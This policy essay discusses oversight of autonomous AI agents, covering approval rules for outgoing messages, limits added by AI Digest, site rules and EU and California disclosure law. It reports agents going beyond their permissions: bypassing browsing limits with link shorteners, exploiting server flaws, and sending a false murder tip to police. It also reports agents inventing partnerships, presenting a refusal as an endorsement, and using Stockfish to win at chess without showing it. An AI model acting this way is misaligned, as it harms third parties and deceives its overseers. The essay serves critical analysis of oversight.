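Willison proposes roughly such a rule for actions that affect other people. His argument, from the posts about the thank-you emails and later experiments, goes something like this:

1. A message from an agent takes time or attention from the person who receives it.
2. That person never agreed to take part in the experiment.
3. Deciding to take up a stranger's time requires human judgement.
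4. Therefore, a person should approve each such message before the agent sends it.

Agents do waste other people's time, though the amount varies a lot. Binksmith thought the thank-you emails wasted very little. Andon Labs' agent Mona, which managed a café in Stockholm, caused more work when it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. Willison notes that the application included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, and the police had to send the application back.

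The second premise is also true, but it applies equally to messages from people. Charities and journalists get email from strangers every day, and few would say a first message needs prior consent. So the argument depends mainly on the third premise.

Willison puts this premise in absolute terms, writing that agents can never have true agency and that contacting a stranger "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". Someone who expects future models to have good judgement will reject that. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that, however good the model's judgement is, the operator should make the decision because the operator is the one who can apologise, pay compensation or face a court.

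The conclusion also depends on the approver stopping the bad messages. Binksmith told Willison that the reaction to the thank-you emails was more negative than AI Digest would have predicted. If so, its staff might have read the email to Rob Pike and approved it. Approval would probably have worked better for the roughly 300 emails about the poverty screener and the word game, because anyone who checked the claims would have found that no charity had adopted the tool. At two minutes per email, reviewing them would have taken ten hours over two weeks, which is manageable for an organisation but a lot for a hobbyist.

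The reply to Willison is that unassisted trials show the public what agents do. Tekofsky points out that the agents invented partnerships and sent spam without human prompting, which benchmarks might have missed. If a person had approved each email, the trial would have tested the agents and the reviewer together, and the published record might have made the agents look much more trustworthy than they were.

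However, a trial can record what an agent tries to send without delivering it. AI Digest could have held the emails in an outbox and published them there, including those with invented partnerships. It would then have missed what the agents did with the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could present Heifer International's refusal as an endorsement only because Heifer had replied. Volunteers who had agreed to take part could supply similar replies, though they might be more patient than a busy charity. Willison seems right about most of these emails. The case for sending emails unreviewed is stronger when a trial studies how people react when they don't expect an agent, but such a trial raises the same objection about consent as the Reddit persuasion experiment.

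### The limits AI Digest added

AI Digest has moved towards Willison's position in response to individual incidents. It published its findings about the 300 emails on 21 November 2025 but didn't tell the agents to stop sending unsolicited email until after the complaints at Christmas. It later required agents to ask for approval before contacting strangers.

The first version of this rule was only an instruction, added to the agents' prompt and repeated in a message to them. Willison thought this was a poor solution, since AI Digest could have disabled the agents' email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for another free webmail account, so some instruction was necessary anyway. An instruction in the Village's standing prompt is also safer than Yue's was, because the server includes it every turn and the agent can't lose it by condensing its notes, though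 the model can still disregard it.

Other limits targeted particular agents. Tekofsky reports that AI Digest removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spent months spreading invented information, and retired Grok 4 because it couldn't use the Village's tools. Removal is the one measure that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, but it also ends whatever useful work the agent was doing. (AI Digest keeps the memories of retired agents, so they can come back.)

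Staff found some misconduct only when they looked at how the agents had got their results. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that had used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves, and the scoreboard did not show this.

Tekofsky thinks all of these events were foreseeable, but that the severity and form of a given failure are hard to predict. This is a fair defence of adding some limits late, but a weaker one of the five weeks, because by then AI Digest had counted the emails and written an article about them.

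### A false tip to the police

Developers also run agents on the live internet, and they have far more staff and data for monitoring than a hobbyist does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of things that Claude models did on real websites and servers:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
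- submitting a sensitive form that they should have left alone
- getting at data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own browsing tool

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies at the federal, state or local level.

In the case that made the news, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page didn't contain a description.

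Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't mentioned forms. A list of prohibitions covers only what its author foresees, and here the author would have had to foresee a model offering itself as a witness to a murder. Banning all forms would have prevented the tip, but also a lot of harmless browsing, because a website's search box is usually a form too. A rule that distinguished between searching a site and sending something to its owners would have been better, though the model would still have had to tell the two apart.

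ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached detectives because it had been marked as spam, for reasons the police didn't explain, so the mistake was contained at the receiving end rather than by Anthropic's own checks.

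Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less serious than earlier incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. That seems fair, judging by their effects. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because Anthropic built the model, ran the test and had the records. An operator with one agent and no monitoring team would probably never have found out.

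Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which also reports that the company has notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic doesn't think its alignment training is sufficient yet for skills such as search and computer use.

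Cutting off agents' internet access is an effective limit, but it prevents a company from observing how they behave online. An operator whose agent runs a newsletter would have to close the newsletter to cut off access.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had this problem. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI agents posted on a public wiki without permission in 2026 and that OpenAI confirmed this in September.

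### Rules of the sites that receive the work

A site can't see how an operator supervises an agent, so it has to make rules about the content it receives. The English Wikipedia has long required operators of automated accounts to get other editors' approval before their bots make changes, and holds the operators responsible for the results. In August 2025, its editors agreed that administrators could delete pages without the usual discussion if a language model had plainly written them and no person had reviewed them. In March 2026, they adopted a guideline against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for basic copyediting and translation. Wikipedia blocked the agent Tom under these rules.

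Hacker News tells its users not to post comments that AI has generated or edited, on the grounds that the site is for conversation between people. The rule makes no exception for good comments, so an agent can't take part in discussions there, however well its operator supervises it.

Open-source projects differ more in their rules on AI contributions. Gentoo, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, has banned AI-generated contributions since April 2024. The Linux kernel project accepts code written with AI, but only a person can sign it off, certify that the project may use it and take responsibility for it. Matplotlib similarly requires a person to understand each contribution.

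Bans and sign-off rules fail in different ways. To enforce a ban, volunteers have to recognise AI writing. Careless work is easier to spot than good work, so they mostly catch agents that would have been unwelcome anyway, along with some people who write like them. Under a sign-off rule, a maintainer can ask the contributor to explain the change. But the contributor may have approved the agent's work without reading it, and finding that out still takes the maintainer's time.

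### Laws on disclosure

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. (In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time for the marking.)

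Operators, whom the Act calls deployers, must disclose that an AI produced a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

A newsletter about EU politics that an agent writes and sends by itself therefore needs a label, unless an editor reviews each issue and takes responsibility for it. A newsletter of short stories probably doesn't need one even without review. The exception gives operators a reason to review what their agents write, but the Article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so an editor who skims 20 pieces in ten minutes might claim the exception.

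Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. National authorities enforce the rules, but by early December 2026 the duty had been in force for four months, too short a time to judge how strictly they will apply it.

China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. The United States has no general federal equivalent. ABC News reports that in September 2026 leading technology executives signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding".

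A California law from 2019 is narrower than the European one. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but an operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". A prosecutor might therefore have to show how much of an account's activity came from the agent. Li's study of Moltbook found this hard to establish, even with two weeks of data on thousands of accounts.

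Disclosure wouldn't have prevented the best-known complaints. The email to Rob Pike came from an address containing the model's name and had a notice at the bottom that he was interacting with an AI system. He knew an AI had written to him, and that was one of his objections.

The European rules also leave out many people who run agents. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The matplotlib agent's operator described the agent as a social experiment. If a court counted that as personal use, the operator would have had no duty under Article 50 to label the attack as AI-generated.
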